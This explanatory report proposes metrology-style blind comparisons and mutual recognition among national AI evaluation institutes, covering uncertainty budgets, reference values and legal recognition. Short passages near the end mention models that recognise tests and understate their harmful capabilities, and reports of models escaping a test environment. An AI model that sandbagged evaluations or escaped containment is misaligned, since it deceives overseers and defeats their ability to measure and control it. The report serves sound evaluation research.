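In the two later exercises, most institutes translated tasks, or annotated and analysed outputs produced by others. This work needs language skills that no single institute has, and it exposed faults in the automated grading. But it doesn't test whether an institute can run a model and get the right score.

| Test | Who ran the models | Did several institutes run the same test? |
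|---|---|---|
| November 2024, GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 | US, UK, Singapore | Yes, with separate scores, but different prompts for SQuAD2.0 |
| November 2024, MMMLU | US | No |
| February 2025, languages | Singapore, Japan, Australia | Two per language, for Japanese and Mandarin only |
| February 2025, cybersecurity | UK | No |
| July 2025, fraud and leaks | Singapore, France, South Korea | No, France and South Korea changed the models or settings |
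| July 2025, cybersecurity | UK, EU AI Office, Australia | A common baseline, with pooled scores |

Only the pilot thus provides enough published data to calculate degrees of equivalence between institutes, and only for three of the network's ten members.

The network doesn't appear to have published a fourth joint exercise. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's meeting in Seoul, covers the network's first guidance document and plans for further guidance on agents, but no new joint test. Two members, Singapore AISI and its South Korean counterpart, have continued on a smaller scale. They jointly tested whether agents leak data in 12 realistic tasks, such as customer service, and found that an agent could complete its task correctly and still mishandle the data.

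## What would a key comparison of AI evaluators need?

Only three AI institutes have published separate scores for the same model and benchmark, and they debugged their tests together. Other published results rarely allow such a comparison. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the model–benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 181 cases, several organizations had reported the same metric, and in 52% of these their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Some of the differences may be due to chance, but readers can rarely check. Of all the results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the limit on the response's length.

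A key comparison could show how much of this disagreement comes from the evaluators. It would need a stable object, an agreed measurand, an uncertainty for every result and a reference value.

### A model as the travelling standard

A model with downloadable weights (its learned parameters) has several advantages as a travelling standard. Every institute can have a copy and check that it is identical using a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Copies don't wear out or get delayed at customs, and all the institutes can test them at the same time.

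A model that institutes can reach only through a company's interface is less reliable, because the company can replace the weights, change hidden instructions or add a safety filter without announcing it. The pilot could check for such changes by running the same tasks before and after the comparison. If the score rose from 60% to 63% and nobody knew when, the half-width rule from the gauge block comparison would add 1.5/√3 = 0.9 points to each institute's standard uncertainty. The company could promise to keep one version unchanged, but the institutes couldn't verify this with a checksum.

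Even with fixed weights, a model's answers depend on the hardware and software that run it. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that software bugs or a wrongly configured chat template, which marks where each speaker's text begins, can degrade a model in ways that are hard to see in its average score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which such technical differences alone produced standard deviations of up to nine points at a temperature of zero.

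The pilot could avoid most of this by sending out a complete software package with the weights. The scores would then agree closely, but the comparison would be too easy, as it was when the organisers of the long gauge block comparison supplied the expansion coefficients. If governments rely on an institute to set up models itself, the comparison should test that too.

### Which score?

The measurand could be the model's score under a set procedure, in which case the protocol would have to fix many details. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, list nine: the prompt template, the chat format, the sampling settings, the length limit, the text that makes the model stop, the rules for extracting answers, the rules for scoring them, the treatment of invalid responses, and the way of combining scores. When they standardised these settings across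 eight cybersecurity benchmarks, nine of ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

A precise procedure can still be flawed. One benchmark in the audit stopped the model at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the benchmark cut it off before it gave an answer. Fixing this and related settings raised its score by 85.9 points. Two institutes that followed the original instructions exactly would have agreed on a score that gave almost no information about the model.

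The other possible measurand is the most the model can do. Each institute then looks for the prompts, tools and settings that produce its best performance. Under the network's guidance, which allows for both aims, evaluators should always score responses in the same way, but how strictly they standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn.

"The most the model can do" also needs a limit, because longer reasoning and more attempts usually raise the score. A usable definition would be the highest success rate an institute can achieve with, say, two million tokens per task and ten working days of preparation.

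### What goes into the uncertainty budget

Suppose an institute gives a model 200 tasks, ten attempts at each, and 60% of attempts succeed. The variance of a single attempt is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose 0.16 of this comes from differences between tasks, and the other 0.08 from the model sometimes failing a task it solves at other times.

NIST's *New Report*, which introduces its publication AI 800-3, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the score on exactly these tasks, from *generalized accuracy*, the score on the wider population of similar tasks. Their standard uncertainties are very different:

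benchmark accuracy: √(0.08/2,000) = 0.6 points

generalized accuracy: √(0.16/200 + 0.08/2,000) = 2.9 points

Treating the 2,000 attempts as separate tasks would give √(0.24/2,000) = 1.1 points, which is wrong for both. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of programming tests, therefore recommends calculating intervals by problem and never pooling the runs.

Benchmark accuracy is the better measurand for comparing institutes, as with the GSM8K scores. The 0.6 points cover only the variation between attempts, so the institute still has to account for the effects of its prompts, tools, software and grading.

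The effect of the prompt varies widely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing found that four wordings of the prompt gave scores between 83.9% and 85.3%. An agent's score also depends on the surrounding software, called a scaffold or harness, which supplies the tools and controls when the agent stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro with one harness and 55.4% with another. It also cites differences of nearly 48 points for a single model on a related benchmark.

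When there is no answer key, the way responses are graded can affect results more than the prompt does. Messing had three AI models judge 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, their disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that changing the scoring method affected estimates of unsafe behaviour more than changing the set of prompts did. Scoring methods with strict thresholds and explicit criteria were more stable.

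*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) seems to contradict this, because its repeated model responses produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as repeated grading. But it used the same group of judges each time, so it measured how consistently they repeated their own grades. Messing measured how much different judges disagree, which is closer to what would happen if each institute chose its own judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding more tasks doesn't reduce the error from that disagreement.

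A budget for the example might look like this. The first figure comes from the calculation above, and the others are invented.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard uncertainty (points) | How the institute could estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between attempts | 0.6 | From the ten attempts at each task |
| Hardware and software | 1.0 | Run some tasks on a second system |
| Details of prompt and tools left open by the protocol | 1.0 | Try several reasonable versions |
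| Grading | 1.5 | Compare several graders with human experts |
| Combined | 2.1 | |

Doubling the number of attempts would leave the total at 2.1 points. An institute that reported only the 0.6 points would understate its uncertainty by a factor of more than three. Messing found that the usual standard errors in real applications were too small by a similar amount, 53–70%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the projected standard error on the safety benchmark by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much gained only another 5%.

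No reasonable uncertainty budget would cover a mistake like the line break. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, different ways of extracting the answer changed the median affected model's score by 1.3 points and the worst affected model's by 79.7. Large, rare errors like these are a good reason to hold a comparison.

### An average or the highest score?

If every institute follows a set procedure, its errors can raise or lower its score, so a weighted mean is a sensible reference value. But the pilot would have to cap the weights. If seven institutes stated an uncertainty of 2.1 points and an eighth stated only the 0.6 points for repeated attempts, the eighth would get 62% of the weight because it had left out most of its uncertainty budget.

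A search for maximum capability is different because most errors make the score too low. An institute can easily miss a good prompt or a useful tool, but it can't make a model solve tasks that are beyond it. Suppose institutes A, B and C report 52%, 55% and 71%, each with a standard uncertainty of 2 points. Their weighted mean is 59.3%, and chi-squared is 52, far above the limit of 5.99. The largest consistent subset is A and B, with a mean of 53.5%. If C found a better way to use the model, relying on that subset would exclude the only result close to the model's maximum capability.

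The highest valid result, 71%, is then the better reference value. A and B would deviate from it by −19 and −16 points, the amount of known capability each had missed. Even 71% is only a lower limit, because a fourth institute might find a better method.

"Valid" matters here because some errors raise scores. The model may have found the answers online, the grader may have been too lenient, or the institute may have adjusted its prompts to the test tasks. In its guidance, the network says that failing to keep tuning data separate from reporting data is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and reporting results only on the rest.

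Picking the highest of several results also favours lucky ones. If three institutes were equally good and each had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be 1.7 points too high on average. With ten institutes it would be 3.1 points too high. So before the pilot accepts C's result as the reference value, C should repeat its test on new tasks and another institute should try C's method.

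### Agreement without an SI unit

Metrologists can often check a consensus by independent methods. A Kibble balance and a silicon sphere realise the kilogram in different ways, so a fault in one is unlikely to affect the other. AI institutes have no independent way to check a score such as "60% on these tasks" that could reveal a shared error, such as the wrongly named file in the July 2025 exercise.

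AI evaluators would also lose the chain of traceability, because they can't use a correct score on one benchmark to calibrate another benchmark, the way a laboratory can use one calibrated weight to calibrate another. A five-point difference may mean much more on hard tasks than on easy ones. When models have learned the old tasks and the pilot institute writes new ones, the two rounds have no common unit for comparing scores.

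National institutes compare their Rockwell hardness scales even though hardness has no natural unit. The scale is defined only by a procedure, in which a machine presses a diamond cone or a ball into metal and measures the depth of the dent. The institutes can trace the force and the depth to the SI, but there is no comparable standard for a prompt or a grader. A consensus between AI institutes would show that they can reproduce each other's scores. It wouldn't show whether the scores predict anything outside the test.

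### What the official guidance asks for

In January 2026, CAISI published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's guidance of July 2026 builds on this draft and addresses evaluators who test other organizations' models.

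Much of what the network asks for would fit into a comparison protocol. Evaluators should:

- define what they want to measure before they start
- record the model version, host, code and settings, and whether the model's safeguards were on
- check automated graders against human judgements
- keep full logs and report uncertainties
- look for cheating in the transcripts

The guidance leaves out agents, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. It therefore gives no rule for deciding whether two evaluators agree.

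One of its recommendations would conflict with blind reporting. It recommends that evaluators detect badly configured models by checking that their early results are broadly consistent with the developer's or other published scores, and investigating large discrepancies. This will catch real faults, but it may also bias results towards the published scores, because evaluators would have no reason to investigate an error that brings their results closer to those scores. In a key comparison, institutes could do this check on a public benchmark instead of the sealed tasks.

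According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft names two sources of variation, the randomness of the model's responses and the choice of test items, and notes that the analysis may not account for the prompt format or the task environment. The Princeton researchers support the draft's structure but want it to cover reliability as well as accuracy, with repeated runs, reworded prompts and reports of the worst failures. In their study of 14 models, accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had barely improved. Their argument also applies to comparisons between institutes, because two institutes could both report 70% even if the model failed different tasks in each test. The pilot should therefore compare results task by task.

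### Proposals for an AI metrology

Several publications call for AI testing to learn from metrology. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the field makes little use of measurement theory and compares the field to a "wild-west". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says in its section on metrology that current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and it expects better metrology to reduce the need for large safety margins.

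Messing's variance estimates and the audit by Berriche and colleagues are more practical because they give numbers that an institute could use in an uncertainty budget. But no one appears to have published a full proposal for a blind comparison of AI institutes, with a reference value and degrees of equivalence.

The main criticism is of standardisation itself. In a draft on its AI measurement research, NIST doubted that anyone could develop a single meaningful method for measuring all of AI. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) instead proposes assessments that each organisation adapts to its own needs. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy website, recommends balancing standardisation with adaptation to different languages, cultures and uses.

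This objection is strong against a universal AI score but weaker against key comparisons, which test laboratories on a few chosen measurements. It still limits the conclusions a comparison could support, because if every ministry or company needs a different test, a good result in one comparison is weak evidence of how well an institute does its other work.

### A workable comparison

A first comparison could use eight institutes, one downloadable model and ordinary software-repair tasks, whose publication would do no harm:

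1. A neutral pilot, such as a university that isn't under test, chooses the model and publishes its checksum. It then commissions 350 new tasks, which can't have been in the model's training data, and tries them on another model to find broken ones.
2. The pilot sends every institute 500 recorded responses to grade. Experts have already agreed on the correct marks.
3. The institutes receive the model and 100 practice tasks. Each prepares the set procedure and its own best method, and sends the code for both to the pilot.
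4. The pilot releases 200 sealed tasks and keeps 50 in reserve. Each institute runs both methods on its own equipment, with the internet switched off.
5. The institutes submit their scores, uncertainty budgets and logs by the same deadline, without seeing anyone else's.
6. For the set procedure, the reference value is a weighted mean with capped weights. If the results are inconsistent, the pilot looks for documented faults and then adds dark uncertainty. For maximum capability, the reference value is the highest result that holds up on the reserve tasks and that another institute can reproduce.

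The grading test in step 2 is the closest this design comes to an external standard because, as in many gas comparisons, its reference value doesn't depend on the participants' results. The test also separates grading errors from errors in running the model.

If all eight institutes had independent standard uncertainties of 2.1 points, each deviation from the weighted mean would have an expanded uncertainty of 4.0 points. The comparison would therefore detect an error as large as Singapore's 6.3 points in the 2024 pilot, but probably not a two-point error. If all the institutes used the same AI grader, its error would largely cancel and the expanded uncertainty would fall to 2.9 points. The comparison would then detect smaller differences between institutes but miss any grader error common to all of them.

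NIST already runs a similar program for developers, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. Announced in July 2026, it tests volunteered models on hidden data in a closed environment, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST is the only laboratory doing the testing, whereas a key comparison would have many laboratories test the same model. NIST would also be an awkward choice of pilot if CAISI, which is part of it, took part. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that the launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform. The environment for a comparison therefore has to prevent the model from escaping as well as from seeing the answers.

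### Leaks, evasive models and short lifetimes

A leak of the sealed tasks would affect the maximum-capability score more than the set-procedure score. An institute that saw the tasks early would gain little under the set procedure, because it can't change the settings. In the search for maximum capability, it could adjust its method to the tasks, and its score might become the reference value for everyone. The reserve tasks offer some protection. If only one institute's score falls on them, the pilot has reason to investigate, because harder tasks should lower every score.

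Publishing the tasks afterwards would let outsiders check the results, but later models might then learn the answers from their training data, so the pilot would need new tasks for each round. Tasks on dangerous subjects cannot be published in full. UK AISI reports that Canada's AI institute favours "selective disclosure", which means withholding sensitive material such as test data on weapons or cyberattacks.

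Models that behave differently when tested are a harder problem. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the second edition of the Singapore Consensus that a model may recognise a test and understate its harmful capabilities. If every institute's prompts give the model the same clues that it is being tested, the scores will all be too low but will still agree. If one institute has built a more realistic environment, its higher score will look like an outlier against a weighted mean, which is another argument for using the highest valid result. Reading the transcripts helps only partly, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as the network's guidance warns.

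A model has little incentive to hide its abilities in software repair, so the comparison sketched here would mostly avoid this problem, but it would also show little about how well institutes handle it. In a later round, the pilot institute could take a model whose score it knows, train it to fail when a prompt looks like a test, and see which institutes recover the original score.

Models become obsolete quickly, but faster comparisons would partly solve this problem. All the institutes can receive digital copies at once, so a round could probably take three or four months instead of the two years or more that many metrology comparisons need. A result would also remain useful after the model became obsolete, because it describes the institute's work, just as PTB's result with one piston describes PTB's work.

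But models change in ways that pressure gauges don't. The stop at the first line break ruined the score of a model that reasoned first, but it would not have harmed one that answered on the first line. An institute could pass with one kind of model and fail badly with the other, so its result should expire after perhaps a year, or sooner if a new type of model appears. Bengio and colleagues also estimate that downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable ones, so institutes would prove their competence on weaker models than the ones governments most want them to test.

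## Would agreement between AI institutes lead to mutual recognition?

Suppose eight institutes run the comparison sketched above, and the British institute and the EU AI Office both come within 4 points of the reference value. A few months later, the British institute tests a new model and reports that the model solves 60% of a set of software-repair tasks, with an expanded uncertainty of 4 points. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, must decide whether to believe this result and then whether to act on it. The earlier comparison helps the AI Office judge whether to believe the result, but it isn't enough to settle either decision.

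Recognition has three levels, and the CIPM MRA delivers only the first two.

| Level | In metrology | What AI institutes would need |
|---|---|---|
| Two institutes get the same score | Key comparisons and degrees of equivalence | Blind comparisons with separate scores and full uncertainties |
| Each accepts the other's competence for a stated kind of test | Reviewed capability claims (CMCs) | A public list of claims, with reviews and withdrawals |
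| A regulator acts on the foreign result | Each regulator decides for itself | Legal power to use the result, and a rule that links scores to decisions |

The third level would probably be harder for an AI regulator than for the FAA. The FAA can work out how large an altimeter error to tolerate and compare that with the certificate. An AI regulator first has to decide what a score means. If a rule required extra safeguards above 50%, a result of 60 ± 4% would trigger it, but 52 ± 4% would leave it unclear whether the safeguards were required. Regulators wouldn't need to share a limit, since two of them could accept the same 60% result and respond differently.

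### What a capability claim might state

An AI institute's claim could be modelled on a CMC. This entry is invented, and its uncertainty is twice the 2.1 points from the earlier example budget.

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of test | Success rate on software-repair tasks, following a set procedure |
| Type of model | Downloadable models that reason before they answer |
| Language | English |
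| Expanded uncertainty | 4.2 points, for success rates between 40% and 80% |
| Covered by the uncertainty | Repeated attempts, hardware, software, prompts and grading, but not the choice of tasks |
| Evidence | One comparison, an audit of the quality system and two outside reviews |
| Expiry | Twelve months after the comparison, or sooner if a new type of model appears |

The claim is worded narrowly so that it doesn't cover a search for the most a model can do, which takes different skills, or a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

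Finding reviewers would be difficult. The network has only ten members, and in its July 2025 exercise only the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cybersecurity agents. They would be the obvious reviewers for one another, and a lenient reviewer might expect leniency in return. An accreditation body or a metrology institute could supply an outside reviewer, who could check the records and the uncertainty budget without being an expert on AI agents. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standing EU group of vetted independent researchers to keep evaluation standards up to date. A similar international group could decide which claims a comparison supports, as the Consultative Committees do in metrology.

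Reviewers could withdraw a claim if the institute:

- missed a reference value by more than the claim allows, and neither found the cause nor raised its uncertainty
- replaced its software, graders or key staff without repeating the checks
- let the test tasks leak
- refused to show reviewers its logs
- found a fault in a published result and didn't tell those who relied on it

Metrology institutes have six months to correct a claim, but the AI claim proposed here would last only a year, so two months seems more suitable. The list should also keep withdrawn claims visible, with the reasons for withdrawal, because someone may still be relying on an old result.

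### What governments have agreed

*Looking Ahead*, a policy brief by researchers (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), makes the most direct proposal for recognition. It suggests that the EU AI Office and UK AISI could "mutually recognise evaluation results", with a memorandum of understanding as a starting point for making results compatible. The proposal is one entry in a long table of ideas, and the brief doesn't explain how either body would establish the other's competence. At the time, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none, so only UK AISI had results to recognise. The AI Office has since run models in the July 2025 exercise.

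Governments have promised less than mutual recognition. In October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed a partnership between their AI institutes (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). They will work on shared standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". This commitment concerns how organisations secure their AI, and doesn't require either country to accept the other's test results. The two governments will also explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges.

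A month later the UK and Norway agreed that UK AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share good practice in testing. Their agreement, the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), creates no legal rights or obligations. The UK and the EU also plan a "digital partnership" for 2027. It could cover AI safety, according to *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026), but the two sides have not confirmed the details and want to safeguard their "regulatory autonomy".

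The main weakness of these AI agreements is that none of them provides for anything like the metrologists' database of reviewed claims. Their lack of legal force is a lesser weakness, because the CIPM MRA isn't binding either.

### Whether a foreign test can count in law

Paskov and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The AI Office may also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Depending on the results, it could request safety measures, impose a fine or, in the worst case, remove the model from the market.

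None of these provisions makes a foreign government's result count automatically. A developer could include a British result in its own evidence, and the AI Office might appoint British experts, but the AI Office would still decide how much weight to give their findings.

Article 39 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer to recognition. It allows testing bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU to assess high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric ones. It doesn't cover general-purpose models, but governments could use the same approach for them by basing a formal agreement on proof of technical competence.

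In 2024, only the EU required evaluations of general-purpose models (Paskov et al., 2024), though other jurisdictions may have added requirements since. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. UK AISI therefore has no compulsory test that a foreign result could replace.

In 2024, sixteen companies made a looser promise to consider, as appropriate, results from outside evaluators, their home governments and other bodies those governments approve. A home government could approve a foreign institute, but a company that ignored the institute's result would break only a voluntary commitment.

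Recognition between the UK and the EU could also make testing harder for UK AISI, which relies on developers to volunteer their models. The AI Office can fine developers, so a developer that expected it to see a bad British result might stop volunteering. In metrology, the customer receives the certificate and decides whom to show it to, but an AI developer with that choice would probably show only the good results. The developer could instead agree before each test that both bodies will receive the result.

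### Unequal access and secret tests

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Less than three weeks later the administration reversed the decision, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

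Recognition would be most useful in this situation. If CAISI had shown in a comparison that it could test downloadable models accurately, the British government would have had some reason to trust CAISI's results for a model that UK AISI couldn't obtain. But a long exclusion would also have weakened UK AISI's claims, because its staff couldn't have stayed in practice on the newest models.

Secrecy causes a different problem, because reviewers can't judge a test whose tasks they aren't allowed to see. Canada's institute supports withholding dangerous test data but wants evaluators to state clearly what they tested and how. That would let a reviewer check the statistics and the grading rules, but not whether the tasks were good. For sensitive reporting, the UK and Canada intend to use the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the US.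 Only four of the network's ten members belong to the alliance. Recognition of tests on weapons or cyberattacks might therefore develop there first and leave out France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU.

Thurnherr and colleagues recommend keeping tests separate when they involve national security or companies' confidential information, since each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. This is sensible for the test data, but a government could still share a final score and its uncertainty. Partners would have to trust the score without seeing the evidence. They would have more reason to trust it if the government's institute had already done well in a comparison on harmless tasks that needed similar skills.

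National interests could also bias the results. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Metrology institutes represent their countries too, but few people gain if a national pressure standard is off by a few parts per million. A government could gain much more from a lenient test of its own companies' models, or a harsh test of a rival's.

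A comparison could test for such a bias by including models from several countries. Suppose an institute's results for dangerous capabilities are within 2 points of the reference value for foreign models, but 8 points too low for a domestic one. Reviewers would have a reason to investigate, even if the institute's average deviation looked acceptable.

### Institutes with no recorded model runs

Some members may not yet be able to support a claim that they can run models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined each member's part in the three joint exercises. They counted all ten institutes in the first two exercises and nine in the third, which the US did not join, for a total of 29 records. For each record, three researchers coded the published evidence on who designed the tests, who ran the models and who received credit.

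The report on the 2024 pilot names only the three lead institutes, so the other seven members have no documented role. Institutes ran models in 13 of the remaining 22 records.

| Institutes | Exercises with a documented role, each | Exercises in which they ran models, each |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, UK | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 |
| EU AI Office, France, Japan, South Korea, US | 2 | 1 |
| Canada, Kenya | 2 | 0 |

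The institutes that led each exercise also ran models. Kenya's part in the design grew between the second and third exercises, when it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore then ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues argue that such arrangements let more countries take part without giving them control over the tests. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

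A report may describe the leads' work more fully than everyone else's, so a missing record doesn't mean that an institute did nothing. The documents also can't show whether an institute was unable to run models or had agreed to do something else. Canada's record resembles Kenya's even though Canada is much richer, which suggests that money isn't the only explanation.

The coding shows which institutes have had practice, but not how well they measure. Singapore ran models in all three exercises, but still had to correct its first mathematics score in the pilot. The EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed. That experience could help support a claim that it can carry out set procedures, but it is weaker support for a claim that it can find a model's maximum capability, because that requires an institute to devise its own methods.

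An institute could also claim capability in part of a test. Kenya could claim competence in grading Kiswahili responses, and Canada in grading Cantonese and Farsi. These skills are scarce, and in the third exercise the automated graders disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Metrology institutes already rely on each other's calibrations in a similar way. But if Kenya and Canada relied on others to run the models, they would be among the countries that gained most from recognition and would be least able to check whether it was justified.

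### The case for partial recognition

The main argument for recognition is that it avoids repeated work. As an invented example, if each institute's test took three weeks of a developer's staff time for setting up access and answering questions, tests by all ten members would take 30 weeks, while tests by two would take six. Thurnherr and colleagues also want to avoid unnecessary duplication but don't estimate how much work it involves. Recognition may save only a modest amount of work as long as few institutes test each new model.

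Small institutes would also benefit from mutual recognition. UK AISI reports that INESIA, the French AI institute, advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. An institute that could accept a foreign result for a common test could spend its time on local languages or on risks that nobody else examines.

But some duplication is useful. The three institutes in the 2024 pilot found the faults in Singapore's settings because they had all run the same test. Suppose one test in ten has a serious fault. If everyone relies on a single institute, those faults may go unnoticed. If two institutes test independently, both are wrong only 1% of the time. In another 18% of cases just one is wrong, and the disagreement will usually reveal the fault. For important models, it would be reasonable for two institutes to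 run each test and for the others to accept the result if the two agree.

This works only if the two institutes don't make the same mistakes. Paskov and colleagues want evaluation software that any institution can run with little extra work, and UK AISI's Inspect platform is an early example. Shared software makes a test easier to repeat, but the same bug could affect both institutes' results. At least one of them should therefore use its own software or grade the responses separately.

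AI institutes could get help with the procedures from national metrology institutes, and some already have ties to them. CAISI is part of NIST, whose staff have piloted key comparisons and reviewed other countries' claims for decades. INESIA, founded in 2025, brings together several French public bodies, including LNE, the national metrology institute. The connection is looser in Britain, where the science ministry set up UK AISI in 2023 and also owned NPL, but the two are separate organisations. Metrologists from NIST, LNE and NPL could run a first comparison and audit the uncertainty budgets, while the AI institutes chose the tasks and models.
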